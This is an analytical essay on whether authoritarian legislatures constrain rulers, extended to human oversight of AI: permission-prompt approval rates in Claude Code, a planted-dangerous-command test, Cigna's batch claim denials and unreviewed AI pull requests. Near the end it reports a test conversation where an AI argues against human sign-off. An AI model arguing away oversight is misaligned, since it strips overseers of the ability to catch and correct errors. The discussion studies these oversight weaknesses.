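| Vietnam | Railway plan, two nominees | Not measured | Railway, 14 years | Ministers, prime minister | Probably a divided leadership | Mostly tolerated, some signs of penalties |
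| Brazil, 1964–1985 | 1.35% of executive's bills | Proposed for 43% of bills | Rent law, almost 5 years | Ministries, sometimes the president | Voters, mayors, local bosses | President removed 92 deputies by 1969, none in the 1980s |
| Argentina, 1976–1983 | 3% of executive's bills | Proposed for 49% of bills | Weeks or months | Ministries and president, not the junta | The armed services | President could not dismiss another service's officers |

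The table's entries use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the six assemblies. For example, the Brazilian and Argentine figures count bills that drew proposed changes, while Noble measured how many words changed in Russian bills. Record-keeping also affects what researchers can find. Argentina's commission kept a file on every bill, so its records may show objections that might have gone unrecorded in Moscow.

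The number of rejections is a poor guide to the rest of the table. China's full congress has rejected as little as the Supreme Soviet did, but Chinese bills change much more before a vote. Brazil and Argentina had similarly low rates of explicit rejection, but only Brazil's legislators lost their seats in large numbers for objecting.

When an objection held, somebody outside the assembly had usually backed it. A ruler can easily override an assembly that has only its legal powers. Wilson and Woldense (2019), in *Contested or established?*, give the example of Venezuela, where the opposition in the National Assembly began a referendum in 2016 to remove President Nicolás Maduro. He shut the assembly down and called for a new constitution that would let him do without it.

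The public may not defend an assembly either. Using surveys from 23 countries under authoritarian or partly authoritarian rule, Williamson and Magaloni found that people trusted the legislature less than the executive in every country except Singapore, where trust in the two was equal. Fear could explain some of this, since telling an interviewer that you distrust parliament is safer than saying you distrust the president. But the gap was largest in Jordan, at more than 25 percentage points, and the question there was about the prime minister, not the king.

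Most of the well-documented constraints fell on ministries. Williamson and Magaloni, drawing on Noble's work, report a partial exception in Russia. The government rejected a proposal to change how the authorities enforced the law on tax crimes, and did not learn that Putin supported it until he sent it to the Duma himself. Officials then delayed the bill and amended it before it became law. This is about as close as the Russian evidence comes to a constraint on the ruler, but it is a weak example because Putin got his law and may not have minded the amendments.

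These disputes are also about fairly safe subjects. Williamson and Magaloni note that the detailed studies of Russia and China deal with budgets, taxes, education and food, and that rulers give legislators less freedom on coercion and foreign affairs. They also note that most detailed research covers a handful of countries, especially those two. Most autocracies have had a legislature, so these few may be unusual. Comparing many countries is the obvious way to check.

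### Investors and expropriation

One way to test whether legislatures constrain rulers is to look at investment. Few people will build a factory if the ruler can seize it at will, so a legislature that stops him from seizing property should go together with more investment.

Wright (2008), in *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?*, tested this on 121 authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2002. He separates binding legislatures, which credibly limit what the regime can confiscate, from nonbinding ones, which a ruler uses to bribe and split the opposition. In his theory, rulers who need domestic investment create binding legislatures, while rulers who depend on oil or other natural resources create nonbinding ones when challengers threaten them. Growth and domestic investment were higher under binding legislatures, and growth was lower under nonbinding ones.

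If Wright is right, binding legislatures constrain the ruler himself. But his account of where they come from makes the result harder to interpret. A ruler who depends on private investors has a reason to treat them well whether or not he has an assembly, and a ruler with oil has less reason to. That difference, rather than the legislature, could explain the growth. The test also requires sorting legislatures into binding and nonbinding ones, which researchers have struggled to do even for single countries after years of archival work.

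Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth confirmed the link between legislatures and growth, then asked whether investors noticed any protection. In *Unbundling the Relationship between Authoritarian Legislatures and Political Risk* (2014), they object that nobody had systematic evidence of authoritarian legislatures restraining leaders, reversing their decisions or removing them for breaking agreements.

In 2011 they surveyed investors together with the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the part of the World Bank that insures foreign investments against political risk. They summarize the results in *Varieties of Authoritarianism*, a newsletter issue edited by Hallerberg and Kayser (2014). Of the respondents, 38 percent said that authoritarian parliaments raise the risk of expropriation, and 1 percent said that they reduce it. Jensen had also interviewed investors and insurers, who mostly reacted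 to questions about these legislatures with surprise or laughter. Yet they knew a lot about the politics of individual countries, including who might succeed an ageing dictator.

Opinions could be wrong, so the three researchers also looked at political risk insurers' ratings of countries. After adjusting for other differences, they found that regimes with several parties in the legislature had no better expropriation ratings than the rest.

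Jensen and his colleagues did find that countries with several parties in the legislature had stronger laws protecting shareholders. Suppose a company's director sells the company's land at half its value to another firm he owns. The other shareholders lose money, although the state has taken nothing. Jensen and his colleagues argue that a legislature gives business interests a place to bargain over rules against such deals, and that the ruler can allow these rules because they don't reduce his power. If so, the legislature may help the economy by restraining company insiders, and the link between legislatures and growth is not evidence that they constrain the ruler or the ministries.

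This seriously challenges Wright's interpretation but does not directly refute it, because his result concerns domestic investment, while the survey and the ratings concern foreign investors. A local factory owner with friends in the assembly might well be safer than a foreign mining company. The number of parties is also a crude measure of how much power a ruler shares. Argentina's commission had no parties, and Brazil's Congress had two throughout the worst of the purges.

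Matthew Wilson and Joseph Wright examined the argument in *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk* (2017), using records of oil nationalization. They separated personalist regimes, where one leader holds most of the power, from other dictatorships. Legislatures were associated with a higher risk of nationalization in personalist regimes and a lower risk in the other dictatorships.

Opposite effects of this kind could produce the flat average that Jensen and his colleagues found. If a legislature cut the yearly chance of a seizure from 4 percent to 2 percent in half of all dictatorships and raised it from 2 to 4 percent in the other half, the average would be 3 percent with or without a legislature, and a study that pooled all the countries would find no effect. It is less obvious why a legislature would make seizures more likely, but perhaps a strong leader uses an obedient assembly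 to give seizures a legal form.

A ministry does not nationalize the oil industry without the ruler's knowledge, so this is better evidence about rulers than most of what the country studies offer. Actual seizures are also better evidence than investors' impressions of the risk. But oil is unusually tempting to seize, and Wilson and Wright report only correlations. A leader who has already concentrated power may be more likely both to nationalize oil and to keep a weak assembly.

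### Powers, budgets and survival

Wilson and Woldense wanted to describe legislatures before using them to explain anything. They drew on data from Varieties of Democracy, a project that combines the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts, to record which of 16 powers the national legislatures of 181 countries had between 1900 and 2017. Six were powers in law, such as approving treaties or granting pardons. The other ten concerned practice, such as whether the legislature questioned ministers or could probably remove the head of state if it tried.

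They then sorted all the country-years by how democratic their elections were and divided them into three equal groups.

| Group | Average number of powers, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Least democratic third | 3.7 |
| Middle third | 6.3 |
| Most democratic third | 9.9 |

Legislatures in the least democratic group mostly had basic powers such as introducing and passing bills. Control over their own funds and the ability to investigate the executive were common only in the most democratic group. Regimes built around a ruling party averaged 6.6 powers, close to the middle group. Wilson and Woldense think this fits Svolik's distinction between established dictators, whom nobody around them can threaten, and contested ones, whose allies can still hold them in check.

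The count shows what experts thought a legislature could do, which may be very different from what it did. The Supreme Soviet was for decades the only body with the legal power to legislate, and it never used that power against anyone. The count also weights every power equally, so the power to grant a pardon counts as much as the power to remove a president. The averages describe how legislatures differ, but they do not show that extra powers changed any ruler's behaviour.

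Legislatures' powers changed slowly. Of 1,230 year-to-year changes, 987 involved gaining or losing a single power. Losses were even more gradual than gains, and Wilson and Woldense infer that legislatures strengthen faster than they weaken. That inference is doubtful, because coups often close a legislature overnight. Closed legislatures may drop out of the count instead of registering as a sudden loss, and experts may tend to repeat their rating from the year before.

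Budget data can show whether legislatures use their formal powers. In The Conversation, Noble examined Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) data on budget bills in 33 non-democracies. A pure rubber stamp would pass the spending figures unchanged, but about three quarters of the states that supplied data reported changes, including both increases and decreases.

So the Russian pattern of amending executive bills is probably not peculiar to Russia. Three quarters may be too high for dictatorships in general, though, since a government that answers detailed questions about its budget is likely to be more open than one that doesn't. Like White's Soviet budget comparisons, the figure also doesn't show who wanted the changes. A finance minister's correction to his own forecast would count as a change, and so would a hospital that parliament forced him to build.

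Many other studies test whether autocracies with legislatures last longer. Hecht's *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* finds limited support for the belief that they do, and attributes this partly to the data. In *The Legislative Power-Sharing in Non-Democracies Dataset*, Hecht (2025) tries to estimate how much real influence each legislature had over policy and state resources. He infers this from several observable indicators and gives a margin of uncertainty for each estimate. The data cover 6,814 country-years from 1946 to 2023.

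The measure clearly improves on asking only whether a legislature existed, but it gives each legislature a single score per year. An assembly that helps a ruler control his ministries could get the same score as one that stops the ruler himself, although the two should affect his survival for different reasons.

A ruler's survival is an awkward test of constraint. He might last longer because his allies can check him and so trust him, or because a harmless assembly takes the blame for his mistakes. A legislature's effect on survival may also depend on what threatens the ruler. The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow* argues that parties and legislatures deter coups in which insiders merely change the leader, because insiders then have other ways to deal with a bad one. These institutions do not have the same effect on other coups,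 so a study that combines all kinds of overthrow could miss the effect.

### Symptom or cause

All of these correlations face the same objection. A legislature may look powerful because the ruler was already weak.

Property can be safer in dictatorships with assemblies even if the assemblies do nothing to protect it. One dictator might depend on officers who could remove him, and so give them seats in an assembly and leave their property alone. Another might have nothing to fear from anyone, keep no assembly and take what he wants. A researcher who compared the two countries would find property safer in the one with an assembly. But if the first dictator closed his assembly, the officers would still have their troops, so he would still leave their property alone. Adjusting for national income or oil does not solve this problem, because no dataset records exactly how much a dictator has to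 fear from his allies.

Pepinsky makes this argument in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2013), a review of three well-known books on dominant parties. He draws on two older lines of thought, about why rational actors design institutions and about social conflict, which both suggest that institutions under dictatorship merely reflect deeper political or economic relations. His essay for Hallerberg and Kayser adds that the same institution will do very different things in different regimes. If so, the average effect of legislatures across countries may not match their effect in any one country.

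In *Institutions, Authoritarianism, and Field Research* (Pepinsky 2012), Pepinsky recalls that when Jensen asked him for research on legislatures and policy in Malaysia or Suharto's Indonesia, he answered, roughly, "no, because that's not who makes policy".

Iran's nuclear policy helps illustrate his point. In the same newsletter, Alexandros Tokhi traces Iran's changing compliance with nuclear rules to the factions that held power. Factions that wanted foreign trade gained influence over nuclear policy in 2003 and halted uranium enrichment. More radical factions later took over the important positions, and compliance got worse under President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who had a friendly parliament. Iran had the same constitution throughout, so anyone who looked only at its parliament's formal powers would have missed what changed.

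Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* makes a similar point about whole regimes by contrasting Tanzania and Guinea. Soon after independence, the two countries looked much alike. Both held regular elections and had a single party whose politicians filled the national assembly. Guinea's assembly met twice a year, but its only formal function was to endorse the laws and budgets of President Ahmed Sékou Touré. When he died in 1984, army officers seized power, disbanded the party and dissolved the assembly. Tanzania's ruling party has remained in power through four peaceful changes of leader.

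Both countries had a legislature, so having one can't explain why only one of the regimes survived. Meng points to the limits on the president. Under Julius Nyerere, Tanzania wrote term limits and succession rules into its constitution, and presidents seldom replaced their vice-presidents. Guinea had no term limits or clear succession rules. Sékou Touré had no prime minister or defence minister for more than half of his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average.

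A vice-president with a secure post has staff, money and time to build a following. If the president breaks his promises, other powerful people know whom to rally around. Meng argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they shift power in this way, and that most parties and legislatures do not.

This supports half of Pepinsky's objection, because it shows how little we can learn about a ruler from the mere existence of an assembly. The other half applies to Meng as well. Nyerere may have accepted limits because he already faced strong colleagues, or because he was less attached to power than Sékou Touré. He stayed until 1985, so the term limits mattered more to his successors. The comparison is also about which regime outlived its founder, and does not show that Tanzania's assembly, or even its cabinet, changed any policy Nyerere wanted.

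Meng exempts some countries from this scepticism, arguing that well-organized parties and legislatures in China, the former Soviet Union and Mexico under its long-ruling party did more than rubber-stamp legislation. That seems right about the Soviet party, but it is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Soviet's fifty years of almost unbroken unanimity.

### How much of the objection survives

Boix and Svolik accept much of this argument, since in their model institutions work only when the ruler's allies can credibly threaten to rebel. But a threat is of little use to allies who do not know that the ruler has cheated them. Argentina's air force would have had its aircraft even without the legislative commission, but it might have learned about the revenue-sharing bill only after the bill became law, when undoing it would have meant a much bigger fight. The air force's military power gave its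 objection force, and the commission let it object in time. Both were necessary, so it makes little sense to call either a mere symptom of the other.

Another response is to study legislatures that the ruler did not choose. In *Preemptive multipartism and democratic transitions*, Skigin and Pérez-Liñán (2025) use 584 country-years of dictatorship in 20 Latin American countries from 1945 to 2010 to study whether having more parties in the legislature makes a transition to democracy more likely. Some rulers allow more parties because they are weak, and weakness could bring about a transition by itself. Others inherit their parties from an earlier regime and find them hard to get rid of, as Brazil's generals did, so the number of parties is a less direct sign of those rulers' weakness.

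In their theory, a ruler allows a free election when repression would hurt him more than a revolt would hurt his opponents. Suppose the opposition would win 60 percent of the seats in a free election, and a revolt would hurt it as much as losing 20 percent of the seats. It will then stay quiet if the ruler gives it 40 percent. If repression hurts him as much as losing another 10 percent, holding on is as bad for him as losing 50 percent, and he prefers this to losing 60 percent in a free election. If the harm to the opposition from a revolt then falls to 5 percent, he has to give it 55 percent of the seats. Holding on is now as bad for him as losing 65 percent, so he does better to allow the election.

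The threat of revolt explains most of the outcome in this example, much as Pepinsky would expect. But the theory also implies that the seats themselves matter, since a ruler who has already given many away has less left to defend. Skigin and Pérez-Liñán find that a democratic transition is more likely when there are more parties, and that this holds when they use the inherited part of the party system to separate cause from symptom.

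This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it may not fully separate the legislature's effect from other causes. Several parties are more likely to survive a coup in a country with strong unions, churches and business associations, and those groups could push for democracy without the legislature's help. The result also comes from one region and concerns how regimes end. A legislature could make a transition more likely without changing any bills while the dictator was in power.

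Timing gives another reason to doubt that assemblies are only symptoms. Estonia's Supreme Soviet, which Moscow set up in 1940, declared sovereignty in 1988, and Brazil's Congress, which the generals kept in 1964, rejected their pay decree in 1983. Neither regime had kept an assembly for that purpose. In both places the assembly became dangerous after the balance of power changed. Pepinsky could fairly say that this change was the real cause, but the new forces found a body with legal authority already in place, and they would probably have achieved less, or taken longer, if they had had to build one.

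On balance, the objection seriously weakens comparisons between countries. We can't safely conclude from them that adding a legislature to a dictatorship would protect property, raise growth or restrain the ruler. The objection weakens the close study of bills less, because researchers can sometimes see that a ministry lost an argument in cabinet and won it after publication. Even in those cases, the winners usually had some power of their own already.

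### Restraint on both sides in Kyrgyzstan

Most researchers in this area look for moments when legislators object. Hummel (2026), in *Mutual Restraint*, asks why legislators in some non-democracies criticize only a little, and why rulers tolerate that criticism. The evidence comes from deputies' votes and the passage of bills in Kyrgyzstan's parliament, the Jogorku Kenesh, between 2016 and 2020.

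In Hummel's account, deputies keep their criticism infrequent or mild enough to stay within limits the regime sets, and the regime does not punish criticism when little is at stake. The regime learns what people want and gives possible opponents something to do inside the system, while keeping control of the decisions it cares about. Each side has a reason to continue as long as the other does. Hummel finds that the Kyrgyz record is consistent with this arrangement, and that how much the legislature matters depends on how strictly the regime enforces the limits.

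If this is right, dissent votes are a biased sample of disagreement. Suppose deputies privately object to 40 of the ruler's bills, 30 of them minor and 10 very important to him. They vote against 15 of the minor bills and none of the important ones. An observer who sees dissent on only 15 bills might conclude that deputies were happy with the other 25, and would be wrong about half of the minor bills and all of the important ones.

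A fall in dissent, like the one in China's congress under Xi, is just as ambiguous. The ruler may have begun to tolerate less criticism without anyone changing their mind.

Vietnam's publicity experiment fits the idea well, since the publicised delegates in the provinces with the most internet access moved to safer work, as they would if they were trying to stay within the limits.

But a ruler who lets deputies complain because he finds the complaints useful has not changed any policy against his will. The arrangement would constrain him only if he also avoided proposals that might push deputies past the limit. Deputies who withhold criticism have clearly changed their own behaviour, so the restraint on the legislature is better documented than any restraint on the ruler.

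Kyrgyzstan may also have been an especially likely place to find such a bargain. In an earlier essay on water agreements in Central Asia, also in Hallerberg and Kayser's newsletter, Hummel classed the Kyrgyz regime among those most uncertain about what their citizens wanted, and Turkmenistan's as the least uncertain. Rulers who know less about what citizens want have more to gain from letting deputies talk. The study period also fell within a decade of parliamentary-style government, although *Kyrgyzstan’s Poison Parliament* (2022) describes parliament even then as only a weak counterweight to the president.

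That decade ended in violence in October 2020, and a much stronger presidency returned. By late 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), President Sadyr Japarov and the security forces were making all the important decisions, and deputies had been stressing their loyalty to him and his security chief Kamchybek Tashiev. Comparing votes before and after 2020 would be a good way to test Hummel's idea. If deputies had been holding back out of caution, tighter limits should have first silenced criticism that was already close to the limit of what was tolerated, and the mildest complaints should have lasted longest.

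## How often people approve what AI systems propose

People who review computer systems' proposals can approve them as readily as the legislators described so far approve bills. Users of a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software, accept nearly every action it asks to take. At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors signed hundreds of thousands of denials that software had selected, reportedly spending about a second on each. The evidence on coding agents is recent and fairly detailed. The Cigna figures date from 2022 and are still the subject of a lawsuit.

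### Permission prompts

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A user asks for something, such as a bug fix, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or needs help. Under the original default settings, it had to ask the user before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. These requests are called permission prompts, and the user can accept one, refuse it or tell the program not to ask again about that kind of action.

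Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 percent. Neither post explains how the company calculated its figure, so the difference may not be a real increase.

Users accept 61 percent of the plans Claude proposes for a task, compared with 97 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many people click through the prompts out of habit, but also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Either would produce a high approval rate. Plans are also easier to disagree with, because they show whether Claude has understood what the user wants.

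The 97 percent covers only the prompts that users saw. By June 2026 about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions. The user has allowed 600 of them in advance and refuses 12 of the other 400. The approval rate is then 97 percent for prompts but 98.8 percent for all actions. If careless users are the ones who switch the prompts off, the 97 percent mostly measures how often careful users approve.

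Anthropic published the figure without any measure of how long people looked at each prompt or how much of the resulting code they later rewrote. A user who reads every command and one who never does could have the same approval rate.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. A turn, the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, typically lasts about 45 seconds.

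| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approve more than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent almost twice as often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Looking only at approvals would therefore give the false impression that experienced users had largely given up supervising the agent.

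This seems right, but the increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it looks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users did not intervene much more often. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32 percent of all interruptions. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same mix of reasons applies to new and experienced users, experienced users correct Claude in about 3 turns out of 100 and new users in fewer than 2.

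Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They may have been unusual from the start, too. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. The default settings explain some of the difference in approvals, since every new user began with the prompts on and had to turn them off.

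Inside Anthropic, the average number of staff interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have had less to correct. A count of interventions therefore has some of the same problems as a count of approvals, because it depends on the quality of the work as well as on how closely people watch.

### A planted command

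Anthropic tested whether reviewers would stop a bad proposal by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor and giving them a coding job in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text had changed.

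Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. A classifier, a separate AI that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

Testers also refused less often as sessions went on, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may be because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

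The experiment is more informative than the 97 percent figure because the researchers knew which answer was right. It may still understate how well users review, since the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic also used the results to argue for a product change. Even so, the true rate would have to be far higher than 13.6 percent for review to be reliable.

Anthropic changed the product so that the classifier replaces most of the prompts. This "auto mode" has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since 14 August 2026, though users can choose another setting. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method. The program goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In late October Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps. The 97 percent figure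 therefore applies to a kind of supervision that is becoming less common. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What users decide besides approvals

Besides accepting or refusing a coding agent's plans and actions, users choose the task, correct the agent halfway through and can rewrite the code afterwards. Anthropic tried to measure part of this in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) by having an AI model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change.

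These percentages depend on what the model counted as a decision, and they weight trivial and important choices equally. But they show how someone could approve every command and still have determined most of what the agent set out to do. They also suggest that users leave most of the technical detail to the agent, and a dangerous command is usually a technical detail. In a typical session, each instruction from the user led to about ten actions.

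### Denials at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the health insurer Cigna reviewed claims. More than a decade earlier, Cigna had adopted a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which was much simpler than a coding agent. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it would pay for with particular diagnoses, and software flagged claims that did not match the list. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the flagged claims went to Cigna's medical directors, who signed the denials in batches.

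Internal Cigna documents showed that the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims.

These figures count denials. The relevant approval rate is the share of flagged claims that doctors agreed to deny, but nobody has published how many they declined to deny. The rate would be 91 percent if doctors accepted the software's recommendation 300,000 times and rejected it 30,000 times, and 100 percent if they never rejected it. The speed of the reviews and the former employees' accounts make frequent rejections hard to believe. It was also unclear how many claims the system had approved without sending them to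 a doctor.

The doctors seem to have had little chance to change anything. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. A doctor signing a batch could not ask for a missing test result or suggest a different treatment.

Cigna made the more important choice when it decided what went on the list. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage. Officials estimated that the change would lead Cigna to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. Until then it had paid every claim for that test without looking at the file, so for this procedure at least, the list replaced automatic payment, not careful review by a doctor. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, explained that reviewing a cheap claim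 by hand could cost more than paying it.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 percent would. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid. His case shows that the system could make a plain mistake, but not how often it did, since people who appeal and win are not a typical sample.

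### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they affected who paid but did not stop anyone from receiving care.

In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) has since denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" at all. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, the company called the 1.2-second allegation inaccurate. It said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial if they agreed with it.

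Nobody can read a coverage policy in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor who already knows the policy might need only one look at a batch of claims with the same mismatch. If the batches were like that, the doctors may have applied Cigna's rules correctly in most cases. They would still have been judging the claims as a group, and the patients who sued say their plans promised a doctor's judgment on each claim.

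### What courts and legislators have done since

Six patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, beginning in July 2023. The court narrowed their case in March 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Three patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna gave evidence that their bills had never gone through it, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits.

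The judge let some of the other plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes the ruling to Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about whether the doctors' approval was a real review.

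The court has not answered that question. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides were proposing to argue until March 2027 over whether the case could cover other patients. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) also mentions a similar case in Connecticut. Cigna's documents may eventually show how long the reviews took and how often doctors disagreed with the software.

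State legislators have acted faster, although their laws cover AI in health insurance generally and not all are responses to Cigna. KFF Health News reports that Illinois and California passed such laws in 2024, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas did in 2025. The Becker's article *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* describes seven more.

State laws differ in how much review they require. Nebraska prohibits using AI as the sole basis for denying care on medical grounds, according to the American Medical Association, and Iowa has a similar rule. An insurer might argue that a quick signature satisfies this, since every PxDx denial already carried a doctor's name. Arizona requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).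 Utah will require the reviewer's independent medical judgment from January 2027. Texas has the strictest rule, which bars automated systems from making a denial even "partly", though a company could still dispute whether a list of codes is such a system.

Some of the new laws will also produce better data. According to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*, Washington requires annual reporting on denials made with the help of AI, and Utah's insurers must publish approval and denial statistics. Those figures should show how often insurers refuse to pay for care. They would also have to include the software's recommendation in each case to show how often a doctor overrules it.

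## What near-unanimous approval of AI decisions can show

Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten of its permission prompts, and Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches. Neither fact settles whether the people approving made any difference, just as a unanimous vote doesn't settle whether a legislature did.

Several writers have compared people who oversee AI with rubber stamps. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that they can easily become "mere rubber stampers", particularly when a system is complex. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers who approved an AI system's targets in as little as twenty seconds. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) lists "fictional human oversight" among the hidden risks of AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that AI could gradually weaken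 human control over institutions. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compares this loss of control to kings becoming figureheads.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) makes the closest comparison, with the emperors of China's Ming dynasty. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself. One man could not handle all the paperwork, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write his own. Approving took almost no effort, while refusing meant working through the whole matter again, so the proposed reply effectively became the decision.

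Niu also points out that an administration that solves every problem leaves the same clean record as one that hides every problem. In Niu's own sample of only ten countries, publicly recorded AI failures became less likely as governments put more services online, which could mean that fewer failures occurred or that fewer were made public.

These writers compare AI oversight with emperors, kings and rubber stamps in general. Applying the research on authoritarian legislatures to AI oversight goes a step further, so the conclusions below are untested inferences.

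### A worked example

Suppose a company reports that its staff approve 99 percent of an AI system's proposals. Their review is real if they would usually change or stop a bad proposal, and nominal if they would sign almost anything. Before seeing the figure, we think real and nominal review are equally likely. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| What we see | Probability if review is real | Probability if review is nominal |
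|---|---|---|
| 99 percent of proposals approved | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Substantial revision before approval | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In a hypothetical group of 200 such companies, 100 have real review and 100 have nominal review. Sixty of the first 100 and 90 of the second have an approval rate of 99 percent. If all we know about a company is that it has this approval rate, the chance that its review is real is 60 in 150, or 40 percent, down from 50 percent. The approval rate should therefore make us somewhat more suspicious, but it is weak evidence.

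Suppose we learn that proposals at this company change substantially before approval, as they do at 30 of the 60 companies with real review and 9 of the 90 with nominal review. The chance that review is real rises to 30 in 39, or about 77 percent. If we learned instead that proposals hardly change, the chance would fall to 30 in 111, or 27 percent.

The same calculation in odds is 1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.9) × (0.5 ÷ 0.1), or 10 to 3 in favour of real review. The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who first thought that only 20 percent of companies had real review would end at about 45 percent on the same evidence.

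Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, among companies with the same kind of review, revision doesn't make a high approval rate more or less likely. This may well be false, because staff who correct a proposal before signing it have less reason to reject it. Suppose that 45 of the 50 companies with real review and substantial revision reach 99 percent approval, but only 15 of the 50 with real review and little revision do. The total is still 60, but the chance of real review given both substantial revision and 99 percent approval is now 45 in 54, or 83 percent. In this example, once we know about the revisions, the approval rate is no longer evidence against real review.

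People can also misread a high approval rate as proof that review is useless. In a test conversation in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), an AI working on legal documents argues against requiring human sign-off. It says that reviewers agreed with it 99.1 percent of the time, and that review is therefore "not meaningfully altering outcomes". But the case it describes has 412,000 documents. If reviewers disagreed about 0.9 percent of them, they would change about 3,700 decisions on which documents were legally protected, and a few of those could matter more than all the rest.

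### Who made the changes?

The revisions in the example are evidence of human review only if people caused them. Noble found that bills in Russia often changed because ministries were still arguing, and obedient deputies submitted the amendments. Similarly, one AI agent can write a proposal, another can criticize it, and the first can rewrite it before a person approves the result. The text can therefore change a great deal, perhaps for the better, without any human influence.

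This is already common in software. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which others can review before it is added. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, 61 percent received no review. They also made a fairer comparison, limited to projects that had pull requests from both AI agents and people.

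| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI agents | 41% | 35% |
| Only people | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 24% | 14% |
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |

People took part in reviewing about 30 percent of all AI-written pull requests in those projects and 31 percent of all human-written ones. But about 26 percent of their comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2 percent of their comments on human-written code.

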